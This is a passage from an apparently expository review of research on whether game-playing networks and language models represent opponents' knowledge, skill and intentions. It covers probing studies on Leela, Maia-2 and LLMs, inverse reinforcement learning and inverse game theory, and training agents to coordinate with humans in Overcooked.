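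Even a positive result would reveal little about how Leela represents other players, because it learned from self-play. In its training games, the same engine chose the moves for both sides, and the network learned to match the results of the engine's search. The opponent it learned to anticipate was a copy of itself, so representing a player who falls for traps or prefers certain openings would not have improved its predictions. At most, the probes show that the network encodes a good reply, which a particular opponent will also play if that opponent is strong or has no choice. To test whether a network encodes a particular opponent's likely reply or just a good one, researchers could repeat the experiment on a model that receives the opponent's rating, using positions where weak and strong players reply differently.

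Leela can also compute information about a puzzle's solution, partly use it, and still choose a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at some intermediate layer but not in its final output. Probes could still identify the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy. Most of these solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced them with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

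### What a model encodes when it imitates a weak player

Maia-2 predicts the moves of people at a given rating. When it predicts that a beginner will leave a knight where the opponent can take it, the low rating might be keeping the network from encoding the threat, or the network might encode the threat and predict that the beginner will do nothing about it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) investigates which explanation is right.

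The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at its lowest rating setting, then switches once to the best move as the rating rises. A blunder is a move that costs more than 10 percentage points of winning probability. Only the rating changes between these predictions, not the board or the network's weights. The researchers always gave both players the same rating.

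They then defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The rest cover the safety of kings and queens, forks, pins and features such as open files. The concepts are relevant to the mistakes, because in 93.6% of the positions the low-rated move failed to address at least one concept that the high-rated move addressed.

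Probe accuracy hardly fell at low ratings. Averaged over all 172 concepts, it was about 96% at each of the 11 rating settings, and for a typical concept it varied across settings with a standard deviation of only 0.57 percentage points. The information was also stored in nearly the same form across settings, since probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, and those trained at the lowest were more than 94% accurate at the highest. Probes might recover some of these concepts from the board even in a network that hadn't learned chess, but that matters less than usual here because the question is whether accuracy falls at low ratings.

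Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the activations at low ratings could support better moves. They froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a separate output layer to choose the move that Maia-2 predicts at its highest setting. They also tried amplifying internal features associated with the concept, without changing the weights. The table gives the share of new positions in which the model chose the best move.

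| Rating setting | Original | Random features amplified | Relevant features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The starting figure of 14.4% is low partly because the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting. The improvement is still striking because the retrained layer receives the same activations as before. At settings where the original model chose the wrong move, retraining also cut the share of moves that failed to deal with the concept from 93.7% to 4.1%.

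To check whether the new output layers had just learned to correct the low-rated activations they trained on, Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only activations from the highest setting. These still reached 80.0% at the lowest setting, so the activations at the two extremes must be similar enough for the same layer to work on both.

Another control makes the result harder to interpret. An output layer trained on one concept generally did worse than the original on positions that depended on a different concept. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer draws on specific knowledge and hasn't simply become a stronger player. But it also means that each layer's training positions gave it a large hint about what to look for. If the right move in every training position deals with a threat on e5, the layer can learn to deal with threats on e5 whenever they appear. The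 low-rated activations clearly contain the threat, but they may not contain the judgement that it matters more than everything else on the board, which beginners often lack. The 82.8% therefore probably overstates how well the model could play at a low rating without that hint.

At a low rating, Maia-2 encodes that a knight is under attack even when it predicts that the player will leave it there, so it is not a model of what a weak player knows. A tutor who read a pupil's knowledge from Maia-2's activations would conclude that the pupil had seen the threat, even if the pupil had missed it. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about simulated students, whose realistic mistakes don't show that the simulation matches what a real student knows.

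A network has to encode a threat to predict well whether a player will miss it. Similarly, ToMnet's input included object swaps that the agent it was modeling could not see. To model what the player knows, a network would also have to encode, separately, whether the player has noticed the threat. The probes could not have found such an encoding, if it exists, because the 172 concepts describe only the board. The game log has no record of what the players noticed, either.

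### Do language models act on what they encode about an opponent?

Maia-2 ignores threats at low ratings because its training rewards predicting mistakes. General language models have a similar gap even when they are told to win. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game: repeated games with two actions per player, a version of Kuhn poker with three players and 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which one player has to hide that they don't know a secret word. The models were not trained specifically on records of these games, but received the rules and the history so far as text.

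In four of five tasks, probes trained on a model's activations just before it chose an action were more accurate than the model's answers when it was asked the same questions in words. These tasks included estimating an opponent's strategy, identifying a hidden card and finding the chameleon. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder kind of probe.

Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" for what the probes recover from the model. They mean it in the game theorist's sense of a probability distribution over something hidden, which implies nothing about the model's mind. They first found a gap between what the models observe and these beliefs. When the prompt described two types of opponent, each with its own fixed strategy, probes on the larger models identified the type with over 75% accuracy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another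 for "red" rounds.

The beliefs also drifted away from Bayes' rule as games went on. After an opponent takes action $a$, the log odds of type $z$ over type $z'$ should change by

$$\log \frac{\pi_z(a)}{\pi_{z'}(a)}.$$

In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, each rock should raise the log odds of type A by $\log(0.6/0.333)$, about 0.59. In the two-action games, the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones fell to less than half its initial value by round 10. Llama's changes were about the right size early on and too small later.

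The second gap is between what a model encodes about its opponent and how it plays. In about 95% of the two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy earned more than the model's own play. For Llama, this response captured 96.2% of the improvement available to a player who knew the opponent's true strategy. The models' habits, such as favouring whichever action was labelled "A", help explain the gap. Steering a model's activations towards a different opponent strategy moved its play in the right direction in only about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

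The payoff result needs less inference about the opponent than it might seem. As a control, Sobotka and colleagues trained linear predictors on the information in the prompt. These predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probes did, because that strategy is roughly how often the opponent has taken each action. The models were failing to act on this simple count, so fictitious play, which does act on it, would probably have captured most of the same gain. The gap is also smaller in stronger models. For GPT-5.4 mini, it largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

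### Goals and false beliefs

All these probes tested for facts about the game, a player's skill or type, or moves that might come next. Goals are harder to probe for because researchers need examples of players with different goals, but they assume everyone in an ordinary chess log is trying to win.

A third version of Sobotka and colleagues' opponent-type task comes closest to a test. In this version, the two types had different payoffs, and each played the equilibrium strategy its payoffs implied. To identify the type, the model had to work out how a player with each set of payoffs would behave and compare that with the history. Probe accuracy was no better than with the coloured rounds, and sometimes close to chance. Yet the larger models chose the best response more often in this version than in either of the easier ones. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded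 directly to the opponent's past actions without representing the type. If so, a model can play well without identifying its opponent's payoffs.

In chess and Othello, both players see the whole board, so neither can have a false belief about the position. Poker allows false beliefs, but the poker probes were tested on which card the opponent held, not which card the opponent thought the model held. When the model bluffs, its real card differs from the one the opponent is led to expect. If the opponents were bots, researchers could calculate which card each should infer from the model's betting, train a probe to predict that card on hands where the model bets honestly, and test it on bluffs. If the probe returned the model's real card, it would have learned to read that card rather than the opponent's belief. If it returned the card the opponent had been led to expect, researchers could then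 steer that signal and check whether the model's prediction of the opponent's next bet changed.

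## Can recorded play reveal what another player intends?

Probes can find only what a network has learned, and training on a log may not require the network to learn what the players intend. This is because players with very different plans can make exactly the same moves until they reach a situation where their plans call for different ones.

### Two plans, one log

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. Suppose a log holds thousands of ten-round matches in which every player cooperated in every round. Some of the players are unconditional cooperators, who would cooperate whatever the other player did. The rest play tit-for-tat, so they cooperate in the first round and then copy the other player's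 previous move.

Since nobody defected, the tit-for-tat players never had a defection to copy, and the two kinds of player left identical records. A model that always predicts cooperation makes no mistakes on this log, but it can't tell the two kinds of player apart. Applying Bayes' rule doesn't help. Every recorded move has probability 1 under both types, so even after a million matches their probabilities are the same as the priors.

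The difference matters a great deal to a learning agent deciding whether to defect. The table shows the agent's total over ten rounds. The last column is for a third kind of partner, who fits the log equally well but cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the match.

| Learning agent's plan | Unconditional cooperator | Tit-for-tat | Never forgives |
|---|---|---|---|
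| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 14 |
| Cooperate for nine rounds, then defect | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Defect once, then adapt to the reply | 48 | 31 | 6 |

If we consider only the first two plans and the first two partners, and $q$ is the probability that the partner is an unconditional cooperator, always defecting has the higher expected score when $50q + 14(1-q) > 30$, which means $q > 16/36$, or about 0.44. The log contains no information about $q$. An agent that assumes its model's predictions still hold after a defection will expect 50 points and may get 14.

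An agent that can play live matches has a better option. In the last plan, it defects in round 1, then cooperates in round 2 while it watches the partner's reply. If the partner cooperates, the agent defects from then on. If the partner retaliates, the agent goes back to cooperating until the final round. Against tit-for-tat, this experiment scores one point less than the third plan, but it distinguishes two types of partner that a million recorded matches could not. It scores very badly against a partner who never forgives, and the agent could not have predicted that from the log either.

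### Many goals fit the same moves

One might hope to do better by looking for the goal behind the moves. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function under which the recorded policy is optimal. There are always many. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, for example. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that a policy determines the reward only up to an arbitrary function $v$ of the state. If the reward $R$ explains a player's behaviour, then so does

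$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')] - v(s),$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Under $R'$, the player collects a bonus on reaching a state and pays it back on leaving. Imagine a chess player who gets 9 points for promoting a pawn to a queen and loses them when the queen leaves the board or the game ends. That player would make the same moves as someone who cares only about the result.

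This kind of ambiguity is often harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one. The ambiguity does harm when the candidate rewards predict the same behavior in the recorded situations but different behavior in a new one, as the guard's two possible goals do in the town with two gates.

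A deeper problem is that people don't play optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and for any reward, some planner produces that same policy. For example, a skilled chess player who wants to win could make the same moves as a player who wants to lose but consistently mistakes good moves for bad ones.

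Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second description, even though it sounds absurd. Turning $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, the pair with the opposite goal and the opposite competence, takes only a few extra symbols in any reasonable programming language, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. Other useless explanations, such as a player who wants nothing and happens to follow this policy, are close to the simplest possible. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation people would find sensible is more complicated than these because it has to specify human biases in detail. Watching the player in more environments may not help, since a player with the opposite goal and competence would act the same way there too.

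They conclude that observers need assumptions about what people want or how they reason, and that these assumptions don't come from the observations. In games, we can rule out the mirror image with the fairly weak assumption that highly rated players usually choose moves that help them win. That assumption doesn't explain particular mistakes. The Lichess player who lost in eight moves presumably wanted to win, but the fatal pawn move could have been an oversight or a gamble.

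### What an equilibrium assumption adds

Inverse game theory extends reward inference to several players at once. Researchers assume that the recorded play is an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's policy is a best response to the others'. They then look for rewards that would make this true.

Even under this assumption, many different payoffs can fit the same play. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but either can catch a hare alone. If an observer sees both hunting stag, then each hunter must earn at least as much from stag as from hare when the partner hunts stag. The payoffs when the partner hunts hare could be anything. Freihaut and Ramponi give two sets of payoffs that fit, and under both, a hunter would keep hunting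 stag even if the partner switched to hare. In an ordinary stag hunt, the hunter would switch too. The observation therefore doesn't show how either hunter would respond to a change in the other, and the prisoner's dilemma log leaves out the same information. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) estimates the whole set of payoffs that fit, which always includes the case where every payoff is zero.

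The assumption fails for the prisoner's dilemma log. If the players care only about points and know that the match has ten rounds, cooperating in the last round is never a best response, yet everyone did it. Either they cared about something else or they were not playing an equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) relaxes the requirement and looks for payoffs under which the recorded play is approximately an equilibrium. The same idea would favour tit-for-tat here. In a match between two tit-for-tat players, neither can gain more than 2 points by changing plan, whereas each of two unconditional cooperators could gain 20. This is a reasonable argument for expecting retaliation, but it depends entirely on the assumption that players don't pass up large gains.

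Noisy play can reveal more than perfect play. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Earlier work had found that inferring a perfectly rational follower's payoffs was hard, so they assumed a "quantal response" instead, in which better actions are more likely but worse ones still occur. In the usual version, the probability of action $a$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where $Q(a)$ is what the action is worth to the player and $\tau$ measures how noisy the player is. It follows that

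$$Q(a) - Q(b) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}.$$

If a player chooses $a$ three times as often as $b$, $a$ is worth about $1.1\tau$ more. A perfectly rational player would never choose $b$, so the log would show only that $a$ is better.

Behaviour alone can't determine both the payoffs and $\tau$, because a careless player with a lot at stake acts like a careful player with little at stake. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) recovers both by assuming that the overall size of the payoffs is known and that the recorded policies provide enough independent equations. If the assumed size is wrong, the method still recovers the relative importance of the things a player values. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) explains that without enough equations, the result is again a set of possible rewards.

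When the assumptions do hold, the inferred payoffs also apply to games nobody has recorded. *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (2022) lists predicting play in similar games as one of the main uses of inferred payoffs. *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) describes work in which economists infer what bidders in online auctions think an item is worth.

An equilibrium assumption can also reduce the amount of data a model needs. Sun and Murphey (2025), in *Structured Imitation Learning of Interactive Policies through Inverse Games*, simulated five agents crossing a shared space without colliding. They first learned each agent's habits as if it were alone, giving a policy $\bar\pi^{(j)}$. They then assumed that the agents' actual policies were an equilibrium in which each agent $j$ minimises

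$$\sum_{k \neq j} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(s_j, a_j, s_k, a_k)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi^{(j)} \,\|\, \bar\pi^{(j)}\right).$$

The first term is a cost for interactions with the others, such as coming too close, which a neural network learned from the recordings. The second penalises departures from habit. After 50 demonstrations, a robot using this method kept a safer distance than one using habits alone and did about as well as the program that had generated the data. But that program was itself a solver for games of this kind, so its data fit the equilibrium assumption closely by construction. The assumption may not hold as well for people in a crowd.

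### Matching the log can leave players a reason to deviate

Someone might copy the recorded players instead of trying to infer their goals. Suppose a behaviour-cloned policy learns from tit-for-tat players who never met a defection. It has no data on how to respond to one, so it might keep cooperating. When two such clones play each other, each earns 30 points, as the original players did. But the best reply to such a clone earns 50 points, compared with 32 for the best reply to tit-for-tat.

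Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, give this problem a general form. They consider a coordinator that recommends actions to a group, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers, and learns from recordings of an expert coordinator. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be what player $i$ earns when everyone follows the policy $\pi$. The value gap compares the learned policy with the expert's policy $\pi_E$:

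$$\max_i \left[J_i(\pi_E) - J_i(\pi)\right].$$

Regret measures how much some player could gain by deviating while the others carry on, with $\pi_\phi$ as the resulting joint policy:

$$\mathcal{R}(\pi) = \max_i \max_{\phi} \left[J_i(\pi_\phi) - J_i(\pi)\right].$$

The regret gap is $\mathcal{R}(\pi) - \mathcal{R}(\pi_E)$. For the clone in the prisoner's dilemma, the value gap is zero and the regret gap is $20 - 2 = 18$. With a single player the two gaps are always equal, so the problem arises only in games with several players.

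Tang, Fang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be large even when a learned policy matches every recorded situation and action. In their example, the expert's players never visit one side state. The expert's recommendation there would make a detour worthless, but recordings of the expert's normal play would never include it, however many there were. If a learned policy makes a different recommendation in that one state, a deviating player can reach a path that earns a point per step. In a game of $H$ steps, the detour then gains $H - 2$, whereas it gains nothing under the expert's policy.

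Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, work out when copying is safe. If the experts play an equilibrium, matching their states and actions exactly recovers it, provided that the log covers every state of the game. Matching only how often each state occurs isn't enough. With imperfect matching, there is one comfortable case: games in which each expert's policy is best whatever the others do. If $\epsilon$ is the cloning error for $n$ players, no player can then gain more than

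$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

by deviating. With two players, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 4, on a scale where the largest possible gain is 20. Such games are easy because nobody needs to know how anyone else would respond. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the best plan does depend on how the partner would respond.

### Mistaking one's own move for evidence

A model that has correctly learned how players' moves relate to their hidden knowledge can still misuse that relationship when it starts choosing moves itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) traces the error to how sequence models, such as language models, treat everything in their input as evidence.

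In a poker example, an expert holds a king, and the opponent is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. The expert can read the opponent's face and bets against the queen but folds against the ace. The opponent always calls. The log records bets and results but not the opponent's face or cards. Every recorded bet wins, so a model trained on the log correctly learns to predict a win after a bet.

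Now the model takes the expert's seat in an online game. It can't see the opponent's face, so it bets half the time, as the expert did. Once it has bet, it predicts a win with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. If there is another round of betting, it will raise with confidence. In the log, the opponent's card ($\theta$) influenced the bet ($a$), so the bet was evidence about the card. When the model bets at random, that link is broken, but the model still calculates

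$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)$$

when it should stay at the prior, $P(\theta)$. The correct calculation treats the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, and learns only from what happens next:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

A model that mistakes its own choices for evidence can let them outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert at five slot machines who knows which one is best. The expert picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. A model that imitates this expert and takes its own choices as evidence multiplies the odds in favour of a machine by 6 each time it picks it. A loss only divides the odds by 3, so they double when the model plays a machine and loses. In two of three runs of 20 plays, the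 model mostly played a bad machine. When it treated its choices as interventions instead of evidence, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are only an illustration, but the doubling follows from the choice and payout probabilities alone.

The problem mostly disappears if the model's observations reveal the hidden fact. In chess the whole position is visible, but the player's strength is still hidden. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can make a model too cautious. Suppose a sacrifice wins only if the player then finds two difficult moves, and most players in the log who tried it failed to find them. A model asked to play like a winner will tend to avoid the sacrifice, even if it would have found both moves. In the paper's card game, choosing three diamonds in a row always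 wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time. When the logged players choose at random, only a third of the winners start with a diamond, so a model imitating winners also starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would play perfectly from there.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their real results removes both errors in the limit. Recordings alone can't do this because, as Ortega and colleagues explain, when the model picks an action the expert didn't, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the model's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording.

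The fact missing from a log can be another player's plan. Suppose people defected only against partners they knew would always cooperate, so the log shows no retaliation for defecting. If a model trained on this log defects and treats its own defection as evidence about its partner, it will conclude that the partner will always cooperate.

Sometimes a player's own choice is evidence about another player. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of a program. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. But the copies will do the same thing, so a copy that cooperates can expect 3 points and one that defects can expect 1. The paper develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and can use such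 similarities. This reasoning doesn't help the poker player, because nothing connects a random bet to the opponent's card, whereas the same program produces both copies' moves.

### What narrows the possibilities

Most logs contain far more than unbroken cooperation, and researchers usually know the rules and the official rewards. In chess, for example, they can assume that players generally want to win, so a program can use the moves to learn about skill, style and oversights.

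Variety in the data also helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both show that if two agents have the same reward but face different dynamics, or discount the future differently, their policies together can determine that reward up to a constant. This works only for some kinds of differences, and only if both agents act optimally or nearly so. Game logs offer plenty of variety, since the same person may play on many maps, at several speeds and against thousands of opponents.

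Recorded deviations give the most direct evidence of what a player intends. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma log each press the wrong button in 1% of rounds. In about 86 of every 1,000 matches, a given player's partner will slip at least once in the first nine rounds, and the log will include the player's reply. A tit-for-tat player then defects 99% of the time and an unconditional cooperator only 1% of the time, so one reply shifts the odds between these two strategies by a factor of 99.

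Deliberate deviations are harder to interpret because people choose when to make them. If players mostly defect against partners they know to be forgiving, retaliation will look rarer in the log than it would be after a stranger's defection. As with the card in the poker example, the partner's character affects both the player's choice and what happens next.

Guarantees are also weak when deviations are rare. Tang, Fang and colleagues show that if the expert spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time in every state, the bound on ordinary cloning's regret gap grows in proportion to $1/\beta$. If the rarest state takes up a thousandth of the log, that factor is 1,000. They propose two remedies. The first gives more weight to recorded situations that a deviation would make common. This removes the $1/\beta$ factor, but it works only if the log contains those situations. The second simulates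 the deviations and asks the expert what to do after each one, which is practical when the expert is a bot but usually not with an old log of human play.

### Which tests would support talk of intentions?

A player's intention determines what they would do if circumstances changed, so researchers testing whether a model has inferred that intention have to change the circumstances. They also have to keep that kind of change out of the training data, because otherwise the model could pass by memorising how players usually respond to it.

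Researchers could test whether a model has learned what a particular player wants by checking its predictions when the rewards change. In the last round of a chess tournament, for example, one player may need only a draw to finish first. A model that has learned what that player wants and how they take risks should be able to use this fact to predict safer moves. It should also predict them better than a model that has learned only how players in general behave when a draw is enough. With bots, researchers can change the reward directly and let the bot plan again.

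A false-belief test needs pairs of situations that differ only in what the player has seen. In StarCraft II, an army might turn back either in view of an enemy scout or just after the scout has left. The model sees the whole map, but its prediction of the enemy's defence should depend on what the scout saw. ToMnet passed a simple version of this test, possibly by learning that distant changes matter less. A better test would include nearby changes that are hidden and distant changes that are visible.

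The best test of how a model expects players to respond is to force one player to deviate from its usual play. In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers could take over one player, make it defect in a randomly chosen round, and compare the partner's reply with the model's prediction. The round should be random so that the defection isn't a clue to what the defector knew. If the partner has only played with cooperators and has always cooperated, even a perfect model can't be sure of the first reply. Its predicted probability of retaliation should match the share of such players who retaliate, and a confident prediction would be a bad sign. After one reply, the model's predictions for that partner should become much more confident.

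Combining these tests would give the most convincing result, because a model would have to use what it learned from one change to predict the response to another. Suppose researchers force an attack from the south in the town with two gates, and the guard stays at the north gate. The model should then assign a higher probability to the guard protecting the granary. If the researchers next move the granary to the south gate, the model should predict that the guard will move there, even during an attack from the north. A model that had learned only how often the guard defends each gate, or how the guard responded to each kind of attack, would predict that the guard defends the north gate.

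## Does learning from human play make an agent a better partner?

A model that has learned only what people usually do might still help an agent work with them. This is easier to test than whether the model has inferred anyone's intentions, because researchers can pair the agent with people and compare scores. In most such tests, recordings of human play helped. Training with varied simulated partners also helped, and combining the two generally produced the best results.

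### Overcooked and the problem of conventions

Many of these tests use a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to study coordination. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it, which earns 20 points for the team. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the hard part is dividing up the work and staying out of each other's way.

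Strong game-playing agents usually learn through self-play, in which they play against copies of themselves. This works well in two-player contests like chess, even though people play differently from the copies, because an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an agent that chooses an option worth 8 points if its partner gives the best reply. The partner replies differently, and they get 1 point, the worst possible result.

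Self-play also produces conventions, which are arbitrary habits that work as long as both partners share them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise. Carroll and colleagues noticed that agents trained by self-play usually stuck to one direction for each part of the job. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

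### Training with a cloned partner

Carroll and colleagues addressed this problem by using reinforcement learning to train the agent with a partner built by behaviour cloning. They recorded between 12 and 17 games by pairs of people in each of five kitchens and divided the recordings in half. They used one half to train a clone as the agent's training partner and the other half to train a second clone for testing.

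Self-play agents scored far lower with the test clone than with their own copies, and the agent that had trained with a clone did much better with the test clone than they did. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent beat the agents trained without human data in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was statistically significant, and in some cases a person and the clone-trained agent outscored two people.

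The clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the test clone, possibly because people adapt. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver a soup, even if someone was standing in the way. People could learn to move aside, but the clone couldn't. The clone-trained agent also gained less in the two kitchens where the clone was a poor imitation of a person.

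An agent can play badly if it relies too closely on a clone. Carroll and colleagues tested a planner that chose its moves based on the exact actions it predicted for its partner. It did well when it had the test clone's true policy, but got stuck in loops when it planned with the training clone instead. The two clones had learned from halves of the same small dataset, so a person would probably differ from either clone more than the clones differed from each other.

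The main result might have another explanation. A clone plays more erratically than a self-play agent, so it exposes its partner to more situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because agents trained in a population, which should have been more robust, failed in the same way as self-play agents.

### Can variety replace human data?

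Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, produced evidence for the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. Their method, fictitious co-play, uses no recordings of people:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play from different random starting weights, so that they can settle on different conventions.
2. Save each agent before training, at about half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners with a wide range of skill.
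3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them.

In their study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing series of agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a model that imitated human play. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to the others, although their preference for it over the agent trained with the imitation model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

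When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained versions of the partners, the agent's average with a human clone fell from 10.6 soups to 4.7. These unskilled partners may have helped because the people in the study stood still much of the time, which a fully trained self-play agent rarely does. The number of partners mattered less. Starting with only four self-play agents gave 8.4 soups, and using more than 32 made little difference.

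This was not a strong test of what human data can contribute, because the clone learned from half of a dataset with five games per kitchen. The simulated partners also varied only in skill and convention, and all had trained for the same reward. An agent trained with such partners can fail when a person wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and tries to make tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless, and training it with more partners who share the same goal wouldn't prevent this.

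Researchers can also create variety deliberately. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains agents whose conventions work badly with each other. In a study of 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, only one of the four agents tested, the one trained this way, beat the average score of people paired with an expert human. The result comes from one kitchen, and its p-value of 0.045 is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

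### Learning a whole range of partners

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, combined the two approaches in a method called GAMMA. It learns a model that can generate new partners from recordings of either people or simulated agents. An encoder $q$ turns a recorded game $\tau$ into a vector $z$, which describes the player's style, and a decoder $p$ uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's actions. In its standard form, training maximises

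$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, h_t) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\right).$$

The first term is behaviour cloning with the style as an extra input. The second term keeps the vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that a vector drawn at random should give a plausible partner. The learning agent trains with a newly drawn partner in each game. A blend of two players' styles, like the averaged vectors in Omi and colleagues' chess model, predicts neither player well but is useful as an extra training partner.

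To make the partners more like people, Liang and colleagues encoded a small number of human games as vectors, drew new vectors from around the average of those, and adjusted the model using the same games. They had 80 people play one-minute games with nine agents in two difficult kitchens. The second kitchen offers both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table gives seven of the nine average scores. The "maximum-entropy" population consists of simulated agents trained to behave in varied ways.

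| Training partners | Human data? | Onion kitchen | Onion and tomato kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Maximum-entropy population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Cloned human | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA model of human games only | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
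| GAMMA model of the maximum-entropy population, adjusted with human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The clone-trained agent beat fictitious co-play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues built their population from eight self-play agents instead of 32, but that probably explains only part of the difference. In Strouse and colleagues' tests, training with eight agents worked nearly as well as training with 32 (9.1 soups against 10.6). Liang and colleagues' kitchens were also harder, and their clone had more human games to learn from.

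The agent that combined simulated partners with human games had the highest average score in both kitchens. Liang and colleagues write that it beat the strongest competing methods by 60% and 43%, but based on the scores in their table, it led the best method without GAMMA by 20% and 9%. In the second kitchen, its lead over the clone-trained agent was not statistically significant (p = 0.426).

We can see what the human games add most clearly by comparing the last row with the GAMMA model of the same population without them. The gain is 10 points in the first kitchen, nearly three standard errors if we treat the scores as independent, and about 5 points in the second, just over one standard error. Human data therefore seems to help, but the model reaches most of its performance without it.

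A generative model can't produce a strategy that is completely missing from its data. Liang and colleagues also tried GAMMA on a CoMeDi population in which no agent had learned to use tomatoes. The generated partners didn't use them either, and the score in the second kitchen rose only from 27.1 to 34.7.

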